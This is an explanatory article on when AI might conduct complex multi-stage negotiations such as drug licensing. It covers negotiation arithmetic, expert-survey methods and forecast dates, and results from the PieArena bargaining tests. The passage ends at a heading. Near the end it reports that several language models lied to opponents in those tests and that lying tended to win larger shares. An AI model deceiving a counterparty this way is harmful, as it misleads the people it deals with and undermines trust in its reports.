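# When AI will be able to conduct complex multi-stage negotiations: expert forecasts and why they disagree

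## What counts as a complex multi-stage negotiation

In a negotiation, parties who want different things look for an agreement that each prefers to no agreement. Companies negotiate licences and supply contracts, and governments negotiate treaties, often through representatives. Computer scientists have tried since the early 1980s to build software that could take a representative's place. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now haggle in ordinary prose. The forecasting question is when an AI system will be able to conduct a complicated negotiation from beginning to end, over months and through several connected stages.

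Some forecasts suggest AI will be able to conduct complex multi-stage negotiations by about 2031, others point to the 2040s, and some people expect it to take thirty years or never happen. Nobody appears to have surveyed experts on exactly this question, so most of the dates are inferred from forecasts about AI in general, from related games and from measured trends. The dates also differ partly because "negotiation" can mean an hour of haggling over a house or four years of talks over a power plant, and a forecaster who pictures the house will naturally give an earlier date.

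### Principals, alternatives and the pie

A principal is the person or organisation a negotiator acts for. The principal's BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", is what it gets if the talks fail. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School traces the term to *Getting to Yes*, by Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton.

Suppose a small biotechnology company wants to license an experimental drug to a larger firm. Another firm has already offered the company $30m, so $30m is its BATNA. The buyer estimates the licence is worth $70m more to it than its own best alternative. Any fixed price between $30m and $70m leaves both sides better off than walking away, and the deal creates $40m of value beyond the two BATNAs, which is called the surplus, or total pie. At a price of $50m, each side gets $20m, a pie share of one half.

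*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models negotiate, gives a general formula for each party's pie share. If party *i* values a deal at *u*ᵢ and its BATNA at *b*ᵢ, its surplus is *s*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ. The total pie *P* is the sum of the surpluses, and the party's pie share is *s*ᵢ / *P*.

Raising the price of the licence from $50m to $60m lifts the seller's share from one half to three quarters but leaves the pie at $40m. Negotiation scholars call this claiming value. Creating value means changing the deal so that the pie grows, which a fixed price alone cannot do. The parties need terms that help both of them or something to trade, either an issue that matters more to one side or a future event they predict differently.

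### What makes a negotiation complex

Several features make negotiation harder, and they tend to occur together: many issues, more than two parties, private information on each side, stages that constrain one another, a timeline of months, and people outside the talks who must approve the result. *Tools for Managing Complex Negotiations*, a review of five theories of negotiation complexity, gives an overlapping list that also includes the outside environment and the relations between the parties.

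The number of issues is the best measured of these. Warsitzka (2020) pooled 172 research articles covering 22,194 simulated negotiations. Adding issues made no difference to how well people exploited the possible joint gains up to a moderate number, but past a threshold, results got worse. His experiments comparing nine issues with five suggest that this happens because people sort a long list into separate mental bundles and then miss trades between bundles. Software need not share this limit of human attention, which is one reason to think that some kinds of complexity will be less of a problem for machines than for people.

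Elapsed time and outside approval are much harder to put into an experiment. *The Practice of Preparation for Complex Negotiations* (Lindholst, Bülow and Fells, 2020) describes a real case. One of the researchers sat in on the seller's internal meetings, but not on the sessions with the customer. In June 2009 a sales manager emailed a possible buyer for a power plant. Formal talks on the contract, worth over €75m, began in January 2012, and the parties signed a conditional agreement in August 2013. The researchers counted 19 meetings with the customer, and the seller's team included 16 people from seven countries. After one session the team thought had gone well, the customer's lead negotiator wrote to them and threatened to approach a competitor. An eight-hour conference call some months later ended without agreement. Near the end, a co-investor joined the talks as a third party.

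Much of the progress on this deal happened outside the negotiating sessions. A sales executive suggested a change to the process that broke the deadlock, and a supply-chain expert solved a technical problem that could have prevented the contract. A good negotiator here had to work out what kind of problem had come up and whom to ask about it, a skill that has little to do with making clever offers.

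Research on negotiation mostly leaves out the stages before and after bargaining. Jang, Elfenbein and Bottom (2018), in *More than a phase*, divide negotiation into planning, bargaining and implementation. They surveyed empirical work by management scholars and found that it was almost entirely experimental and concentrated on two-party bargaining, whereas specialists who advise practitioners put more weight on preparation and on carrying out the agreement.

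### Two meanings of "milestone-based"

People often call long deals "milestone-based", a phrase that can describe the talks or the contract. Talks are milestone-based when the parties advance by agreed steps, such as signing a confidentiality agreement, settling outline terms, checking the facts, drafting the contract and getting it approved. A contract is milestone-based when some of the money is due only if a later event happens.

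Multi-stage talks and conditional payments can each occur without the other. The Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen* describes a homeowner who offers a builder a 5% bonus for finishing on time and charges a 5% penalty for delay. They could settle those terms in one conversation. Conversely, a company might negotiate in stages for two years to buy a factory and then pay a flat price. The two also require different skills. An AI system that proposes a sensible bonus clause has shown that it can reason about probabilities, which is no evidence that it can keep a negotiation on course for a year. It is clearer to call the talks a multi-stage negotiation and the conditional sum a milestone payment.

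The drug licence has both. Suppose the seller puts the chance of regulatory approval at 60%, the buyer puts it at 40%, and they have provisionally agreed on a fixed $50m. They then replace that with $100m payable only on approval. The seller now expects to receive 0.6 × $100m = $60m and the buyer expects to pay 0.4 × $100m = $40m, so each expects to be $10m better off, ignoring discounting and attitudes to risk. With the BATNAs above, different terms work out as follows.

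| Payment | Seller's surplus | Buyer's surplus | Total pie | Seller's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50m fixed | $20m | $20m | $40m | 50% |
| $60m fixed | $30m | $10m | $40m | 75% |
| $90m on approval | $24m | $34m | $58m | 41% |
| $100m on approval | $30m | $30m | $60m | 50% |
| $120m on approval | $42m | $22m | $64m | 66% |

Any milestone payment between about $83m and $125m is better for both sides than the fixed $50m. Within that range, a larger payment increases both the total value of the deal and the seller's share of it, so the parties create and claim value by negotiating the same number. The range widens as the parties disagree more about the odds. In a sports contract used as a teaching example by MIT OpenCourseWare, the player puts the chance of winning the title at 60% and the team puts it at 10%, so each bonus dollar has an expected value of 60 cents to the player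 and an expected cost of 10 cents to the team.

The two estimates cannot both be right. If the true chance of approval is 50%, the buyer pays $50m on average, the same as under the fixed price, and the extra $20m of pie existed only in the parties' forecasts. If the seller is right, the buyer pays $10m more on average than under the fixed price. The swap can still be worth making, since it lets the parties close a deal without settling who is right, and the buyer avoids paying for a drug that fails. But the seller has run the early trials and may know things that the buyer does not. The Program on Negotiation quotes this warning from Guhan Subramanian, a professor at Harvard. If the seller eagerly accepts the milestone payment, the buyer should probably raise its own estimate above 40%. A seller who claims 60% but refuses any milestone payment has given the buyer a reason to lower it.

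### The licence from first contact to renegotiation

The arithmetic above takes a minute or two, but the rest of the deal takes much longer, and what happens at each stage narrows the choices at the next.

The negotiation starts with exploration, when the seller's negotiator picks which firms to approach and finds out who makes the decisions inside them. The venture capital firm a16z advises biotechnology founders to ask at the outset how the drug company reviews and approves partnerships internally. It also warns that proposing an upfront payment of $100m to a partner who expects $5m may damage the relationship. The negotiator also decides how much to disclose, which cannot be undone, before the other side has signed a confidentiality agreement.

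Then the buyer checks the facts, which is called due diligence. Lynch and Barrett's *Contract Basics*, a course by a licensing director at the drug company AbbVie and a partner at the law firm WilmerHale, explains that the findings affect both the value of the deal and the way the parties share risk. Say the buyer's scientists find a safety problem and cut their estimate of the chance of approval from 40% to 30%. If all of the $70m depended on approval, the licence is now worth $52.5m to the buyer. A fixed payment of $50m would leave the buyer a surplus of only $2.5m, while a payment of $100m on approval would now cost it $30m in expectation and leave $22.5m. The negotiator has to see that the same bad news wipes out nearly all of the buyer's surplus under the fixed payment but leaves most of it under the payment on approval.

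The parties often start agreeing outline terms while the checking is still going on. They write a term sheet that sets out the scope of the licence, the territories, each side's responsibilities, and the payments. The term sheet is usually not legally binding, but it becomes the basis of the contract, and a negotiator who tries to reopen it later will lose trust or have to concede something else. So before conceding exclusive worldwide rights in the term sheet, the seller's negotiator needs to consider how those rights will affect later clauses.

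The contract has to define "approval" exactly, specifying which regulator, which disease and which version of the drug. Lynch and Barrett tell their students to look for ways a buyer could avoid a milestone payment on technical grounds. For example, a payment tied to a filing with the European Union's regulator may never fall due if the buyer files with individual countries instead. Or the buyer may drop the lead drug, develop a back-up compound, and argue that the payment covered only the first product. Such gaps can cost the seller more than a poor price would. If the seller's negotiator leaves one that gives the buyer a one-in-four chance of escaping payment on a successful drug, the expected $60m falls to $45m, and the seller would have done better with the fixed $50m. The buyer also controls whether the drug gets a proper chance to succeed, so the contract normally obliges it to make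 "commercially reasonable efforts". The parties then argue over whether that means the efforts of a typical company of the buyer's size or the efforts this buyer would make for its own product.

The people who approve the deal are mostly absent from the talks. In the power-plant case, senior management had set the commercial limits before formal negotiations began, and the negotiators on both sides would normally go back to their organisations for ratification. The licence negotiator therefore has to bargain with both the other company and their own board, which may not like the terms the other company will accept.

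Years of work remain after the contract is signed. Somebody has to check that the buyer is making the promised efforts, claim the $100m when the event occurs, and deal with changes that nobody foresaw. The healthcare company Abbott describes managing the partnership, with changes "as necessary", as a stage of its licensing process. If the buyer wants to shelve the drug in year three, the parties negotiate again from new positions. The other firm's $30m offer has probably gone, and the seller's BATNA now depends largely on what the termination clause entitles it to take back, such as trial data and regulatory filings, so neglecting that clause in the original negotiation weakens the seller's position in this one.

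### Three thresholds that forecasts confuse

People who predict that AI will "be able to negotiate" such a deal may mean any of three achievements, which could happen many years apart.

The least demanding standard is performing well in an exercise. In *PieArena*, two negotiators exchange messages for at most six rounds, and every possible contract has a fixed payoff for each side. The human comparison group consists of business-school students, though Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students did about as well as professionals. They list the two-party format and the fixed payoffs as limitations. One of their scenarios closely resembles the choice between an upfront sum and a payment on approval. An exercise like this covers what the table above shows, but very little of the story that followed it.

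Matching professionals reliably in real negotiations is harder, and it is also harder to tell when a system has done it. A real negotiator has no payoff table and must learn what the principal wants. Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues point out in *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf* that people often have trouble stating their preferences and may reverse them when the same outcome is described differently. Reliability matters too, because a system that negotiates nine licences well but gives away the back-up compound in the tenth may be worth less to a company than a competent but unexceptional professional, and the company may not discover the mistake for years.

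People decide whether an AI system may commit its principal, and its skill is only one of the things they will consider. Baarslag and colleagues separate an agent's capability from its freedom to act, and an agent can have one without the other. Trading programs buy and sell without human intervention, even though most follow simple prewritten rules. Skilled human negotiators, meanwhile, often lack the final say. The team selling the power plant could decide much within its mandate, but the final agreement needed ratification. Leaving aside whether the law would let an AI sign, if it had to be able to bind a company alone to count as conducting a negotiation, those professionals would fail the same test. Someone who expects highly skilled AI negotiators by 2031 may therefore not disagree with someone who expects that no board will ever let one sign unsupervised.

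## How the dates are estimated and what they are

Forecasters estimate the dates of AI advances mainly by surveying experts, collecting predictions on open forecasting websites, or extending a trend in some measured ability. Most published forecasts are about other things, such as AI that can do every job, so estimating a date for multi-stage negotiation also requires judging whether it is easier or harder than those.

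### Asking experts

A researcher can ask for a year ("By when is there a 50% chance that AI can do this?") or for a probability ("What is the chance that AI can do this by 2046?"). Someone with settled beliefs who names 2046 in answer to the first question should say 50% in answer to the second.

In practice, the two ways of asking produce different dates. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked half of them to name a year for a given probability and the other half to give a probability for a given year. One question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the raw answers. The median researcher who named a year put the 50%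 date 20 years away. Among those who gave a probability, the median chance was only 30% within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. The wording alone therefore moved the median date from about 2043 to about 2063.

AI Impacts combined the two sets of answers. Because respondents answered about different years, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's three points to estimate that person's probability for every year. They used a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for how far the curve stretches in time.

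An expert might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which were the median answers among the researchers who named years. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years comes close to all three, with 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 53. The curve also gives a chance of about 69% within 30 years, although nobody asked the expert about 30 years.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can match any two points exactly but often misses the third. Adamczewski shows an example in which a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, nearly erasing the respondent's 10% doubt. He tried curves that pass through all three points and found that the overall result barely changed. How the experts' answers are combined matters much more.

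### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose one expert is sure that AI will first be able to conduct a complex multi-stage negotiation in 2031, and another is sure it will be 2056. We could combine their forecasts by averaging their probabilities for each year. The average is 0% before 2031 and 100% from 2056. In between, it is 50%, because one expert says 100% and the other says 0%. We could instead average their dates, which gives about 2043, a year neither expert predicted.

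Averaging the probabilities keeps the disagreement visible, but it doesn't identify one year as the 50% date, since every year from 2031 to 2055 fits. If a third expert is sure that it will never happen, the average probability is 33% from 2031 to 2055 and 67% from 2056 onward. There is then no average date, because "never" can't be averaged with years.

Surveys have a milder form of this problem. In 2023, the mean answer for the 50% date of HLMI was 1,310 years away and the median was 20, because a few enormous answers raised the mean. For this reason nobody averages the dates directly. AI Impacts averages the probabilities, while Adamczewski uses the median expert, though he rates his confidence that this is an improvement as "very low". For the three experts above, the median date is 2056.

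Some statisticians prefer a third method, the geometric mean of odds, because an ordinary average barely reflects how extreme a forecast is. In Adamczewski's example, one pair of experts gives forecasts of 1% and 10%, and another gives 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary averages are almost the same, 5.5% and 5.05%, even though the lower forecast in the second pair is a tenth of the lower forecast in the first. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% and 1.0%. But this method fails when any expert is certain, as both are in the 2031 and 2056 example. Adamczewski could not use it on the survey because too many of the fitted curves came close to 0% or 100%.

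Researchers also have to decide how to treat people who answer "never". *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Of the 164 who finished, 15 gave at least one date more than 5,000 years away, which the researchers took to mean never. They discarded answers they could not analyse numerically, apparently including these. Leaving out these respondents, about one in eleven, would make the group look more optimistic than it was.

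### What AI researchers answered

The latest AI Impacts survey came out in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. The combined forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 edition, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues used for the sample.

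The same survey's second question about human-level AI concerns the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2116 in the 2023 edition and 2098 in the 2024 edition, 69 and 56 years after the dates for HLMI.

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations makes little sense in theory, because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should beat them at every occupation too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of forecasting methods (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), suggests that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey question covers only whether such machines could be built. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey find the size of the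 gap unclear.

People may take "task" to mean something short and self-contained, like translating a page, and "occupation" to mean months of connected work with other people. If so, 2042 is a poor estimate for negotiation, because selling a power plant over four years seems much more like an occupation than a task. The survey doesn't test this explanation.

News reports and summaries tend to quote the earlier date. The announcement *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) acknowledged that its headline year was biased because it left out the occupation question. For the 2023 edition, Adamczewski combined the answers to both questions, using the median expert, and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. With the original method and only the HLMI question, the chance was 20% by 2031. He recommends quoting two points on the curve rather than a single year. That seems right, because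 the middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% that full automation would be feasible by 2048.

These dates estimate when AI will be able to do the work, whether or not people allow it to. AI Impacts told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Under this wording, a drug company's board that would only ever deal with a human negotiator would not delay HLMI.

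The survey also covered some individual occupations. Adamczewski plots the results for four of them: truck driver, surgeon, AI researcher and retail salesperson. Of these, the salesperson's job is probably the closest to negotiating. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do it by 2043. Among respondents who were asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, 85% named 2043 or earlier. But retail salespeople rarely bargain over contracts, and their sales usually end the same day.

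### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The most recent large panel gives a later date than 2042, although it answered well over a year after AI Impacts' respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026 from AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events).

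The Institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional (measured by performance in 2025) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this would happen, they then gave a year. The median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

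The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, but people often drop that assumption and quote 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is 50% likely. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and half of that probability falls by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts in about 2057. This conversion is rough because it multiplies medians that may come from different people, but 2050 is clearly several years too early as the date for an overall 50% chance, which is how most readers understand it.

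The question is also about what panellists will agree on, and they could be wrong or slow to agree. The same was true of earlier questions on the same panel. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, the Institute corrected its report after criticism. The report had presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The corrected version presents it as the average expert's prediction of the share of panellists who will say that the state of AI most closely matches that scenario.

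For negotiation, the 90% threshold is the biggest difficulty. A licensing director also values drugs, reads trial results and drafts clauses. If leading the talks made up less than a tenth of the director's tasks, a system could do all the others very well and count as AGI under this definition, yet still be very bad at leading talks.

### Who gets asked

An online poll from October 2026 gives far earlier dates than the Institute's panel. Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the answers. About 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% said it would never arrive. The median answer therefore falls between 2029 and 2031.

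Part of the difference comes from the definition. The poll required a system to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is far easier than beating nine professionals in ten in every office job. The sample was also small, and people who think AGI is close may be more willing to answer a poll about it. The poll came months after the panel's survey, during a period of fast progress, so some of the gap may be a real change of mind. The published figures don't show how much of the gap each cause explains.

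People who build AI systems expect more from them than other people do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at Anthropic, which makes Claude, with American adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, against 5% of American workers. Anthropic's staff see new models early and work in an occupation where AI already does a lot. Both facts could make them right about their own jobs but not about a sales manager's. They also have a financial interest in the technology's success.

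However, people closer to the field sometimes give later dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a survey by Toby Walsh in which two groups of AI and robotics experts gave median dates of 2065 and 2061 for HLMI, while online readers of an article about a poker-playing program said 2039.

### Open forecasting platforms

On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, anyone can make predictions. Somebody writes a question with resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Users spread their probability over possible dates and can change their forecasts whenever they like. The site combines these into a community forecast that gives recent predictions more weight. When the event happens, the site scores each user by how much probability they had put on the correct date. In a prediction market, participants bet money and the price serves as the forecast.

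Forecasts on a platform can change within hours of a new AI system's release, whereas AI Impacts' 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. However, the platform's participants are self-selected, and its questions need criteria that an outsider can check, which favours events like passing a named test. It would be very hard to resolve a question about whether an AI had "competently" negotiated a confidential licence. Some forecasting questions do involve bargaining because they are about Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances.

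Metaculus has separate questions for a "weak" and a "strong" form of general AI. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of this kind have moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, or around 2030. They found this shift even where the criteria include robotics, which a negotiator doesn't need. The five-year figure is only a rough guide, because it is a round number covering several questions and comes from a report that language models drafted and RAND's researchers checked. Elsewhere they put the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s.

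### Extending a trend

To extrapolate, a forecaster uses a measure of what successive AI systems can do, fits a trend to it, chooses the level that would count as success, and calculates when the trend will reach that level. If the measure is now *M*, doubles every *d* months and has to reach *T*, the wait is *d* × log₂(*T* / *M*) months.

With a doubling time of six months, a 64-fold improvement takes six doublings, or three years. If success really takes a 1,024-fold improvement, the wait rises to five years. So a forecaster can badly underestimate how hard negotiation is and still be only a couple of years out, provided the trend holds and measures something negotiation depends on. But if the doubling time is a year rather than six months, even the 64-fold improvement takes six years.

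The best-known trend of this kind is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. The argument for a date around 2031 relies on it. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions "tentative extrapolations" on which AI would automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects even faster change, judging by the title of a November 2026 update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). In an intelligence explosion, AI systems rapidly improve their successors. If one happened in 2027, most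 of the other dates in this debate would be far too late.

Unlike research projects and software, a negotiation has an opposing party with its own interests, and a programmer can usually test whether the code works. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, argues more broadly that using benchmarks to anticipate when AI can do people's jobs is "fundamentally flawed", even with tests as careful as OpenAI's GDPval, which hundreds of experts helped to build from realistic work tasks. For negotiations that last months, forecasters don't yet have a benchmark to extrapolate from.

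### Forecasts about negotiation itself

Yossi Levi, who founded Car Dealership Guy, predicts that AI agents will negotiate car purchases with each other by 2029. A buyer's agent would send the preferred vehicle and financing details, and the dealership's agent would respond. The prediction is reported in Cerca News' *AI Agents Could Begin Negotiating Car Purchases With Each Other* (2026), an automated summary of an article in Texas Border Business. Levi also founded Gettacar, a digital car retailer, so he knows the trade but has a commercial interest in its automation. Buying a car involves a few issues and takes hours or days, so the prediction could come true with agents that couldn't negotiate a drug license. It also depends on what businesses will do, as well as what AI will be able to do.

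*Time for change?* (Haggenmüller, Oehlschläger and colleagues, 2022) covers the same period with a different method. It uses the assessments of negotiation experts to build five scenarios for negotiations between buyers and sellers in 2030: "digital intelligence", "business as usual", powerful networks that lead to collaboration, powerful networks that lead to one side's predominance, and a system crash. The scenarios help companies prepare for several futures, but they don't give a date for AI negotiators. The study came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, so its experts had not seen a chatbot negotiate in everyday language.

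A Delphi study would suit the question better. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds, reading one another's reasons and revising their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a three-round Delphi study of AI risks that MIT researchers ran with 272 experts in late 2025. The surveys above mostly asked people who understand AI systems but may never have sat through a contract negotiation. A Delphi panel on negotiation could include both AI researchers and people who have spent years negotiating licences.

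### The forecasts side by side

Dates in the table are for a 50% chance unless it states otherwise.

| Who answered | What the question was | Date | How far from multi-stage negotiation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yossi Levi, in Cerca News | AI agents negotiating car purchases with each other | By 2029, no probability | Close in subject, but short and simple |
| Negotiation experts, in Haggenmüller and colleagues | Scenarios for buyer–seller negotiation | Five pictures of 2030, no date for AI | Close in subject, but not a forecast of ability |
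| AI researchers in 2023, in Adamczewski | Machines able to do a retail salesperson's job | 2043 when asked for a probability, earlier when asked for a year | Fairly far: little bargaining, short sales |
| 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024, in Portfolio | HLMI: every task | 2042 | Includes negotiation, but demands much more |
| The same survey | Every occupation | 2098 | Includes professional negotiators, but demands much more |
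| 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, in AI Impacts | HLMI; every occupation | 2047; 2116 | As above |
| The same researchers, in Adamczewski | Both questions combined | 2073 | As above |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (quartiles 2039 and 2065) | Broad, but could leave out leading the talks |
| Superforecasters, same panel | The same | 2047 | The same |
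| Experts and superforecasters, same panel | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | 2030 and 2028 | Far: no opposing party |
| Metaculus users, in Sarma and colleagues | Weak and strong general AI | Around 2030 | Fairly far: depends on specified tests |
| 103 AI researchers in October 2026, in Playtech | AGI at the level of a well-trained person | Middle answer 2029–2031 | Broad, but loosely defined |
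| Trend extrapolations, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | Months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028, tentative | Long, but no opposing party |
| People at AI conferences in 2018, in Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks people do for pay | 2028, 2043 and 2068 | Depends on when negotiation gets automated relative to other work |

HLMI covers every task, including negotiation. Someone who expects HLMI in 2042 must therefore expect AI to be able to negotiate a drug licence by then, and could reasonably expect it much earlier. The HLMI dates are therefore upper limits for negotiation rather than estimates. The software and research forecasts don't limit the date in either direction. A person can agree that AI will finish months-long research projects in 2028 and still doubt that it will handle a customer who threatens to go to a competitor.

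The missing judgement is easiest to see in the 2018 survey, although its respondents answered before today's language models existed. They thought AI would be able to do half of all paid tasks within 10 years, 90% within 25 and 99% within 50. If long negotiations are about as hard for AI as the typical paid task, these answers imply 2028. If they are harder than 90% of tasks, the answers imply 2043 or later, and if they are among the hardest 1%, after 2068.

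## The view that it is about five years away

People who expect AI negotiators soon tend to describe a trend without giving a date. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) says the "current trajectory points toward" a vast economy of AI agents, which would deal with one another faster than people can supervise. *Project Deal* (Kevin Troy and co-authors, 2026), which reports an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, concludes that a world of agents transacting for people "isn't far away". Neither gives a year by which AI could negotiate deals that take months. A forecast of about 2031 has to combine evidence of how well language models already bargain with evidence of how quickly they are becoming able to finish longer pieces of work.

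Bargaining exercises and tests of long work complement each other, because the exercises have an opponent but are short, while the tests last for hours but have no opponent. Much of a licensing negotiator's work away from the table also resembles the long tests more than haggling. So an optimist can say that AI already has the bargaining skill and is quickly getting better at long tasks. But nobody has yet shown an AI doing both together, and people disagree about whether skill in short exercises carries over to long talks.

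### Exercises against business-school students

The main evidence on bargaining skill comes from PieArena, a set of six-round exercises that Zhu and colleagues adapted from an MBA course. Each negotiator sees only its own payoffs and BATNA.

Two of the six scenarios concern a job offer with several issues, such as salary, start date and location. Two involve haggling over a single price. One concerns a licence with an upfront payment and a bonus on regulatory approval. In the last, no deal can benefit both sides, and the researchers used it to drop models that couldn't walk away. They started with 326 models and ended with 13.

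They also collected 167 negotiations involving students. In 23, two students negotiated a job offer with each other. In the other 144, a student negotiated with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

The 23 student pairs created 87% of the largest possible pie on average. When two copies of the same model negotiated the same job, GPT-5 created 96%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also did significantly better than the students, meaning by more than chance would easily explain. Claude Opus 4.5 (80%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (75%) did significantly worse. The newer GPT-5.2 created 92%, which was not significantly different from the students' result, so a later model isn't always a better negotiator. Two copies of a model may also understand each other more easily than two strangers do, which would inflate all the models' scores.

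The head-to-head results are more informative. In the first exercise, 89 students each tried to sell a property to GPT-5, negotiating only the price. The main analysis uses 68 of these sessions, chosen so that each side spoke first equally often and half the GPT-5 agents had extra software (described below). GPT-5 got 60.3% of the available gains and the students got 39.7%.

The students were always the sellers and GPT-5 was always the buyer, so if the exercise favours buyers, some or all of GPT-5's lead could come from its role. In the other price haggle, which only models played, Zhu and colleagues estimated how much each role was worth after allowing for skill. Their estimate implies that two equally good negotiators would split the pie about 60 to 40. The property sale was a different scenario, so buyers may not have had the same advantage there, but a role can clearly give an advantage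 as large as GPT-5's margin.

The second exercise avoids this problem. Students negotiated a job offer with several issues against GPT-5, with the roles of recruiter and candidate assigned at random. It was a take-home final assignment, and the students had just been coached on how to trade concessions between issues. In the 40 of 55 sessions included in the main analysis, the students took 53.8% of the pie and GPT-5 took 46.2%. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time.

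According to the paper's summary, GPT-5 "matches or exceeds this human baseline in our evaluation settings", which seems fair if the claim is limited to those settings. GPT-5's lead disappeared in the more complicated exercise, but the students also had more coaching and time for that one, so the comparison can't show that complexity was the reason. With only 40 sessions, either side could have a modest advantage that the test missed.

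### Planning, arithmetic and lying

Zhu and colleagues also gave the models two extra pieces of software, one to track the state of the talks, including what the other side seems to want, and one to set goals and tactics for each round. With both in place, none of the 13 models did significantly worse than the student pairs at creating value. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 80% to 90% of the possible pie, and Grok 3 rose from 85% to 96%. GPT-5, already at 96%, gained one point. In the property sale, the extra software raised GPT-5's average share, but chance could explain the increase.

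An optimist can take this as good news for long negotiations, where notes and plans should matter much more than they do over six rounds. Ordinary software can supply both without a new kind of model. The argument is reasonable, but the exercises are too short to test it.

The models' arithmetic improved abruptly between generations. GPT-4.1 calculated correctly 5.4% of the time and GPT-5 99.6%. Grok went from 15% to 94% between its third and fourth versions. In a deal like the drug licence, a negotiator must keep recalculating what a payment on approval is worth, so this improvement turns a disqualifying weakness into a minor one. However, the extra software made some of the weaker models worse at arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 80% to 57% in the scenarios with several issues. The researchers suspect that the models had too much material to handle. A licence negotiation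 produces far more material than a job-offer exercise, so the problem could return in longer negotiations, even for models that now calculate almost perfectly.

Lying doesn't show the same steady improvement. Other language models judged how often each negotiator lied, and the researchers checked a sample of these judgements against people's. Grok 4 had a lie rate of about 11%, GPT-5.2 about 34% and Gemini 3 Pro about 40%. Models often lied more when they were negotiating only the price. The rate for o4-mini-high, a small OpenAI model, rose from 6% with several issues to 47% with one. In a negotiation over price alone, the other side can't check a claim about costs or a rival offer. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a somewhat larger share.

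In the drug licence negotiation, the buyer would have months to check the seller's claims, and a lie about the trial results could end the talks. So a model may score well in a six-round negotiation partly through behaviour that would fail in a longer one. Grok 4 had low rates of lying and still negotiated competitively, which suggests that a model doesn't need to lie much to do well.

The licence scenario has no human comparison because only models played it. But all of these results come from models at least about a year old. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and Clubic, a French technology site, reports that the model runs the company's personal agents. If anything, the exercises understate what current systems can do.

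### Agents trading real belongings

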